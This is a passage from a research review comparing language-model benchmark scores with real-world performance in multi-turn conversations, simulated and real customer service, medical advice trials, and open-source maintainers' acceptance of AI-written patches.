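| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The grading favored the conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in a conversation but had only one try when given the complete instruction. Stronger models generally lost about the same share of their score as weaker ones. In a separate test on 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o became much less consistent even when the researchers split an instruction between only two messages.

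Laban and colleagues split the fall in scores into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's best runs were still fairly good, with the 90th percentile falling from 82 to 71, but its 10th percentile fell from 68 to 24.

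This division partly reflects how the measures are calculated. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail. If a model passes such a task in anywhere from two to eight of ten runs, the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th is 0. A fall from ten successes to five therefore counts entirely as lost reliability, and so does a fall from ten to two. The result shows that models could usually still find the right answer in some runs, but the average is the relevant measure for a user who has only one conversation.

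### Early answers that later messages do not correct

Laban and colleagues link the fall to four behaviors. Models propose a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on that answer even when it is wrong, and their later answers grow longer as they patch it. They give the first and last messages too much weight relative to those in between. They also write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions, and may later treat these as the user's requirements. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek R1, wrote replies that were 33% longer on average and did no better than the other models.

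If a model's earlier answers cause the drop in scores, removing them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this with five models on the same six kinds of task. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models had lost an average of 0.186 when the instructions came in pieces, so the edit recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

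The average change is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Scores on tool calls rose by 0.22, but scores on Python functions fell by 0.13, perhaps because the earlier code was mostly right and the model needed it. Across the pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded after the edit, and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these results would have changed without the edit, since a model can write a different reply each time. Li and colleagues therefore compared the edit with simply generating the last reply again, using 40 conversations with one of the models, Qwen3-14B. The edit scored 0.36 higher, so chance variation does not explain the whole effect, although these were selected conversations and the typical benefit is much smaller.

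A model's earlier answers therefore seriously hurt its performance in some conversations, but they do not account for most of the average loss. Part of the rest probably comes from difficulty combining details that are spread over several messages. Repeating all the earlier details in every new message helps with this, and recovered 15% to 20% of the loss in Laban and colleagues' test. Warning the model that the user might leave things out raised scores by only about 1%. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to combine all their requirements into one instruction, and then to paste that instruction into a new conversation.

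### Results for newer models

Newer models lose less accuracy, but the improvement varies by test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

Li and colleagues found that when instructions came in pieces instead of all at once, scores fell by 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that reasoning did not prevent the problem in DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, and proposes rewriting the conversation as one explicit instruction before the model answers.

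The loss is smaller when the model looks up facts in documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions, each requiring several facts, across multiple messages and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. A message such as "it was created by that person" is a poor search query on its own. In other conversations, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. The search method with the best results on complete questions lost the most points.

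The strongest contrary evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). It separates three things users do in conversation: revealing details gradually, correcting earlier details, and moving on to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant. Every conversation ended with the same complete request as the original task, and the researchers graded only the final result. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates when the user did each of these things twice.

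| What the user did | Math | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Revealed details gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Corrected earlier details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Moved on to a related task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored only three to six points lower when details arrived gradually, except in search, where it scored 19 points lower. The coding test had 50 tasks, so six points there is three tasks. In math and database queries, changing the task lowered scores more than gradual detail did, probably because the model has to keep some earlier details and discard others. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request at every message, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a task change rose from 65% to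 75%, still short of 80%.

These conversations were short, with two messages after the first when the user only revealed details. That may partly explain the small losses, though GPT-4o had trouble with only two messages in all. A strong model can evidently handle a user who adds a detail or two to a simple request. The evidence is worse for longer conversations and for users who change direction.

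Training can also reduce the weakness. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* presents a method that rewards a model for answering correctly and for holding back while information is missing. The method raised performance on Laban and colleagues' test from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that small open models can close most of the gap by learning from their own answers to complete instructions.

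### A customer, an agent and a written policy

In customer service, an agent has to learn what the customer wants over several messages while following rules the customer may not know. τ-bench, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, tests this with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A simulated customer receives a script, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain conditions. The agent has to question the customer, check what a written company policy allows, and use tools to read a database of orders or reservations and make the right changes.

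An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as expected and the agent's messages contain any information the customer was supposed to get. The customer's first message can be vague, because the script holds the missing details.

Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, because a company's agent will get the same kind of request from many customers and needs to handle each one correctly. Each attempt is a new conversation in which the simulated customer may word things differently, so pass^k also covers some of the variation between customers. In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

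A high pass^k, however, is evidence of reliability only if the grading is sound. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The grader compares databases, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct whenever the right response is to refuse the request. Because such an agent does the same thing every time, its pass^k would be 38% for any k.

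More recent models do better on a single attempt. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5.2 agent on all 165 tasks with 31 different models playing the customer. The agent solved up to 77.8% of the tasks with these simulated customers and 63.6% with real people.

### Real people in the customer's role

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer on the retail tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, solved 67.0% of them with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of customer model moved the agent's score by almost 9 points.

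They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. To choose the tasks, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o in both roles and grouped them by number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each of the six levels, 18 in all, and each participant did four.

The simulated success rate on this selection is 50% by design, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. The two averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and moderately difficult tasks look easier. On tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people instead of 60%.

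Chance may explain part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 15% will fail five times in a row 44% of the time, so some tasks were probably in the lowest group through bad luck and would have done better in any new set of runs. This argument does not work for the moderately difficult tasks, because GPT-4o solved about 68% of all retail tasks in simulation, and luck alone would tend to move a group at 60% up toward that average, not down to 39%. But each group has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change the result substantially.

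The gap also varied between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were small and could be due to chance. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives one success rate for everyone, so it cannot show differences between groups.

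### How people differ from simulated customers

Real customers write less and are less polite than simulated ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tend to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain, while simulated customers are more likely to politely try another approach.

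An agent that receives every detail in the first message has little need to ask questions, so these habits probably raise scores. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". GPT-5.2 succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers than it did with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than realism.

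Some failures with real people are the customer's fault. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some participants misunderstood the script or carried out only part of it. A real shopper has no script to misread, so role-play may make people seem more difficult as customers than they are. But real shoppers also misremember orders and leave things out, and an agent has to cope with that.

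People also disagree with the automatic grader about what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge the result after each conversation. Of the attempts that the grader had failed, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those it had passed, they considered 33% failures or only partly successful. The grader passed 63.6% of attempts overall, so participants disagreed with it in nearly half of the conversations.

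The participants were not always right. A customer cannot see the database and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. The grader accepts only one final state, and a pass does not show whether the agent was frustrating to deal with. A company would need to know whether the agent followed the policy and whether the customer got what they came for.

### What this means for tests with simulated users

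LHAW and SWE-Clar, two of the tests of clarifying questions described earlier, also use simulated users. Their comparisons keep the simulated user the same, so they are still good evidence that questions help. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a real client may give a very short answer, change their mind or ignore later questions, and none of the studies with real customers covered software work.

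Subtracting a fixed amount from a score obtained with simulated users can't correct it, because the error varies. GPT-5.2 scored up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people, while in Seshadri and colleagues' study the two averages were close and the errors depended on task difficulty. Scores from different simulators are also hard to compare, because a 9-point difference between simulators can exceed the gap between two competing agents.

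Agents' rankings might be more reliable than their scores, as Hardt argues is true of benchmarks in general. But each study paired people with only one agent, GPT-4o in one and GPT-5.2 in the other, so neither can show whether the agent that does best with simulated customers also does best with real ones.

Better simulators would help, but more capable models do not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When the researchers added descriptions of real customers' habits to GPT-5 mini's instructions, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

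One recommendation is to use simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with real users. The benchmark's report would state whether the agents ranked the same with real users as with simulated ones.

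## Medical advice: the model alone, the model with a patient, the model in a clinic

People who ask for medical advice often don't know which details matter. A doctor asks where the pain is and when it started because the patient may mention neither. Models do very well on exam questions, which come with those details already selected. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that models such as GPT-4o get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, and that health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients.

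Researchers have tested GPT-4o in three medical settings, with very different results. The missing details came from members of the public in the first, a simulated case record in the second, and clinicians in a working clinic in the third.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants read a scenario, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

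One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, usually a search engine. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no person involved. An answer about the condition counted as right if it named at least one that the doctors considered relevant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
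|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | No significant difference from people with a chatbot |

The control group was clearly better at naming the condition than people with a chatbot, but the chatbots made no significant difference to what people chose to do next. The research group's summary, that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment", is therefore right about the first task but too strong about the second. The choice of what to do matters more to a sick person, and people with a chatbot chose wrongly more than half the time.

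### Where the information was lost

Two kinds of failure could produce these results. In a model error, the model has all the relevant facts and still gives a wrong answer. In a communication failure, the model doesn't get all the relevant facts, or it gives good advice that the person doesn't take in.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. In 16 of the 30 conversations, the first message contained only part of what the participant knew. Some participants added more later, unprompted or because the model asked.

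One participant with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, caused vomiting and seemed to follow takeaway meals, but did not say where the pain was. Pain in the upper right of the abdomen would have pointed toward the gallbladder. The model suggested indigestion without this information, and the participant gave that as the answer.

The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to get emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room, which could be fatal. Rabanser and colleagues measured the same sensitivity to wording in agents.

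Participants also failed to use some of the good advice they received. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but far fewer participants included one in their final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant. Participants had to choose among them without the medical knowledge to tell which were relevant.

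For GPT-4o, these figures give a rough estimate of how much was lost at each stage:

| Stage | Relevant condition named | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole scenario | 94.7% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-4o talks with a participant | 65.7% | 29.0 points |
| The participant gives a final answer | At most 34.5% | At least 31.2 points |

Model error accounts for only about 5 points here. The rest of the loss occurred in the exchange between participants and the chatbot, about equally in each direction. This breakdown is approximate because participants could name the right condition without the chatbot's help, and the model had a different prompt when it worked alone.

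The results were different for choosing what action to take. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 35.3% of cases even when it had the whole scenario, and the exchange with a person raised the error rate by at least another 20.5 percentage points. Model error was therefore the larger known source of wrong choices. Better conversation alone would not have made GPT-4o a safe guide to whether someone needs an ambulance.

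Users aren't to blame for these communication failures, because a patient can't be expected to know that the location of a pain separates gallstones from indigestion. Doctors learn to ask about this, and to check that the patient has understood what to do. A chatbot that offers medical advice to the public needs both skills, but an exam doesn't test them.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

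Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They first gave the models questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored high enough to pass. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people who used that model got the matching scenario right.

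The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that had the same scenario and instructions. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with at most 34.5% for people. The simulation was more realistic than an exam because it included a conversation, but it still made the chatbots look much more useful than they were. Simulated customers also inflated GPT-5.2's customer service scores.

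Participants in the trial were acting, like the people who played customers, so real patients might have done better or worse. Participants had a written account of all the important symptoms, while real patients have to decide for themselves which symptoms to mention.

### A diagnostic system that has to ask

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did much better on a test in which the relevant facts were also missing at the start. Microsoft published the study in Science in October 2026. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticized the usual multiple-choice tests, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

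An earlier version of the study, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains how the system and its test work. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. A single language model plays five doctors who debate each step:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses.
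- One picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- One looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- One checks the panel's work for mistakes and inconsistencies.

The published study used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, against 36.1% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On the more typical emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the journal cases.

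The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because the journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive, and a general physician would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The result is still strong evidence that an AI system can start with very little information and work out what to ask for.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of the cases. The patient had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, a detail that a patient with weak legs might never think to mention. It identified scurvy as a possible cause and confirmed it by measuring the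 patient's vitamin C.

Strong models score well even without the panel of doctors. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% on the journal cases with a simple prompt and 81.9% with the panel. The panel had a larger effect on the cost of the tests, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

With the simple prompt, GPT-4o, the model from the Oxford trial, solved 49.3% of a set of extremely hard cases by asking questions, while physicians without reference materials scored about 20%. Yet at most 34.5% of the people who consulted GPT-4o about much more ordinary problems named a relevant condition.

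One difference is the prompt. Nori and colleagues told each model that it was a diagnostic assistant and should ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Someone with a stomach ache doesn't type those instructions. In LHAW, too, the agent's instructions strongly affected how often it asked questions. The other main difference is who answered the questions.

### What the simulated record supplies

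A language model called the Gatekeeper answers MAI-DxO's questions. It has the entire case file, including the final diagnosis, but reveals a finding only when MAI-DxO asks for it. It does not interpret results or give hints. The setup is therefore a fair test of whether a system can choose good questions, but the Gatekeeper supplies several things that a patient does not.

One case opens with a doctor's summary of a 52-year-old man who has a fever and "hypoxemic respiratory failure", along with a scan result and a blood measurement. The patient would probably have said that he felt hot and couldn't breathe. Someone has already separated the important facts from everything else happening in his life.

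The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language, and it answers truthfully if the fact is in the file. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this directly, the Gatekeeper confirmed it, and the system reached the correct diagnosis for $795. The same model without the panel suspected a reaction to antibiotics, spent $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. Asking was the right decision, but a real patient might have been too embarrassed or confused to admit it, and the system would have needed another way to find out.

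Test results are always available too. The original case files don't cover every test a doctor might order, and at first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for the missing ones. This revealed which tests the original doctors had not thought worth doing. Nori and colleagues removed that clue by having the Gatekeeper generate realistic results that fit the rest of the case. As a result, even an unusual test immediately returns a result consistent with the correct diagnosis. In a hospital, the test might take a week, be unavailable or give a misleading result.

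Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but after discussion they concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the Gatekeeper doesn't leak answers, but the review did not test whether patients would have given the same replies.

The journal cases also include no healthy people or people with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache do not have a brain hemorrhage, and a system that orders scans for all of them would cause harm. The emergency cases in the published study are closer to ordinary practice, but they also come from records that hospital staff wrote.

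Finally, MAI-DxO submits its diagnosis straight to the grader. In the Oxford trial, about half the loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, when the participant had to recognize and use the suggestion. That failure cannot happen in Microsoft's test because no patient has to understand the answer.

The same limits apply when a model only reads a patient's record. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model received emergency patients' medical profiles and histories and gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model did well with limited information, but someone else had already talked to the patients and written down their answers.

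### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

In a clinic, a trained person can handle the part of the exchange that went wrong in the Oxford study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), tested this at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda worked with OpenAI on the study, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

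The assistant, AI Consult, used GPT-4o and ran in the background of the electronic record. It checked the clinician's notes at key points in the visit, such as after the clinician entered a diagnosis. A green mark meant it found no problems, yellow meant the clinician might want to look at its advice, and red meant the clinician had to look before continuing, though the clinician still made every decision.

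The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to work with the assistant and others to work without it. Independent physicians then reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

The assistant prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These are useful gains for a tool that uses a 2024 model, and they came from visits by real patients with ordinary complaints.

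History-taking errors fell the most. AI Consult could flag an important detail missing from the notes while the patient was still in the room, so the clinician could ask about it. In the Oxford trial, the same model often lacked such details, and nobody with medical training was there to ask for them. Clinicians using AI Consult also didn't have to write prompts or decide when to consult it, because it read the notes they were already writing.

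However, the reviewers judged the visits from those notes, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did. The study also did not establish that patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

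Getting clinicians to act on the advice also took effort. Penda trained them, had colleagues encourage them to use the assistant, and tracked how often they left a red warning unresolved. They did so in more than a third of visits early in the rollout, and in about a fifth later on.

Other clinical tools have had much less success. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several, including two systems that draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. In a trial of both, doctors used them in only about 30% to 34% of visits. One shortened the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no significant effect.

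A medical tool can do far worse at a new hospital than its developer's figures suggest, even without any communication failure. One example is a sepsis warning system from Epic, a company that makes medical record software. The system is not a language model and calculates a patient's risk from hospital records. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well it separated patients with sepsis from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found a score of 0.63, and at the alert threshold the system missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

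### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford trial used three chatbots from 2024, so we can't infer from it how often people go wrong with the models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors when they have all the facts. They may also be better at asking for missing ones, since GPT-5.5 lost little accuracy in most of Tack and colleagues' short conversations in which details arrived gradually. It is less clear how much a better model helps with the last step, when a worried person has to understand and follow the advice. A chatbot could help by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list of possible conditions, but measuring the effect would require a trial with people.

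Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. KSL reports that the study will test whether the system can judge how urgently patients in the emergency waiting room need care. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent assessments, and Microsoft gave no start date.

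Such a study would replace the Gatekeeper with patients who forget things, misunderstand questions and describe symptoms in their own words. If the system's accuracy fell, the researchers could give it the physicians' notes on the same patients to find out whether it had missed facts or misjudged them. Hospital staff would still decide what happens to each patient, so to learn whether MAI-DxO could advise someone at home, the researchers would also have to ask patients what they understood and what they would have done next.

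## Open-source projects: what maintainers accept and how long developers take

Maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge into its code. A patch that passes a benchmark's tests is useful to them only if they would merge it. AI saves a developer time only if asking for a patch, checking it and correcting it is quicker than writing it by hand. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has studied whether AI meets these two conditions.

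### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set that OpenAI had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. It appeared in METR's *Notes*, which METR describes as rough, unpolished research updates. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they covered 95 of the set's 500 tasks.

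The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, which were the original fixes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any other proposal, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason.

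Most of the AI patches (265) had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, so it left nearly all the failed patches out of the review. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. However, Aggarwal and Hu judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix on 23% of the tasks in Verified. If METR's small sample contained unusually few valid patches that failed the tests, the study overstates the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions by a few points.

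### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and their standards change. If METR had ignored this, it would have blamed the agents for rejections that a good human patch might also have received.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected rate would be 50%. The corrected rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

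Without the correction, the average gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted a patch on about 23%, or 33% with the correction. By these averages, maintainers would reject about 60% of passing patches without the correction and a little over 40% with it. The invented figure in the earlier illustration, where seven in ten passing results met the project's standards, was somewhat high for models of this period.

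The 68% figure comes from 47 patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. But even if the true figure were 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

METR also asked the maintainers how far each patch had come toward being mergeable. Even when it counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there, the models scored only about half as well as they had on the tests. This means the maintainers were not mainly objecting to small flaws in nearly finished work.

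### Reasons for rejection

Some rejected patches passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed the problem but broke something elsewhere in the project. Still others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them with poor code. A benchmark that only runs tests would record this as a large improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

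An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (August 2025), covered larger changes. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two big projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff examined 15 of its patches in detail and judged that none was ready to merge.

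| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core behavior missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed the hidden tests, so the 25% is a single patch. But all 15 patches had at least three of these problems. Those that passed had nearly as much trouble with tests, documentation and formatting as those that failed, so the hidden tests gave little information about the rest of the work.

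In one of the 18 tasks, the agent's code had the kind of flaw that tests miss. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while counting characters as a reader sees them, so that a family emoji made of several joined symbols counts as one. METR considered the instructions specific and unambiguous. The function counts characters by adding one to the number of boundaries it finds between them. It therefore treats an empty text as having one character, and its later check for a count of zero can never succeed. It still returns the correct answer for an empty text, so a test of that case passes, but the next developer to work on the function would have to figure out why the check is there.

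METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests and 42 minutes to finish the average patch. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task. The estimates are rough and came from people who did not maintain the projects, but they suggest that the agent had done a useful part of the job.

### Standards that nobody puts in the request

Someone who asks a colleague for a new function rarely adds that it needs documentation, tests and the usual formatting, because regular contributors already know. Large projects also list many of these rules in a contributor guide, so an agent can often find them. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems, and notes that each one can be easy to correct once someone points it out.

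Other standards concern the person behind the patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers who review pull requests written by AI. Of the respondents, 66.5% want the automatic tests to pass before they start reviewing, and 56.9% want a clear description of the change. But 41.8% also require evidence that a known human will maintain the code, which an agent can't supply by writing a better patch. Only 19.2% apply the same criteria whoever the author is. The maintainers in METR's study did not know which patches came from AI, so acceptance may be lower where reviewers do know.

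The strictness of these standards varies by project. In *are llms not getting better*, a discussion of METR's results, one developer admits to merging everything an AI writes for a one-person project and dealing with problems later. That developer would accept many patches that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

A benchmark can include such standards if experts write them down. For FrontierCode, the benchmark with short task descriptions mentioned earlier, Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading covers correctness, the quality of the agent's tests, its style and whether it changed more than it needed to. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. This shows that the problem persisted in models newer than those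 in METR's review, but it doesn't show how often maintainers reject AI patches in general, because the subset contains the hardest tasks and stronger models have appeared since.

A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that only one in nine included a performance test. In most cases, the tests merged with a fix also passed on the old, slow code. A maintainer also approved the Sphinx glossary fix that broke links in other projects.

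Review standards may also be falling. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents. If this continues, acceptance rates could rise even if patches don't improve.

### Limits of the maintainer review

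Each agent in METR's review had one attempt and received no feedback. A human developer normally gets comments, revises the patch and resubmits it, so the study measures the quality of first submissions. METR does not conclude that the agents could not produce acceptable work.

The review also differed from ordinary practice. The maintainers had no continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR instead told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests because it had not told the agents to write any, and this request favored the AI patches. Because the issues were old, maintainers might have recognized human fixes that were already in the project. If that made them more willing to accept human patches, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

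METR tested one benchmark with one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Acceptance rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 points a year, but among models that led the field at release the difference falls to 4.1 points, with an error margin several times larger. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed. A participant in *are llms not getting better* objects that the study mixes top models with cheaper ones and ends just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 brought a noticeable jump in quality.

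### Sixteen developers with and without AI

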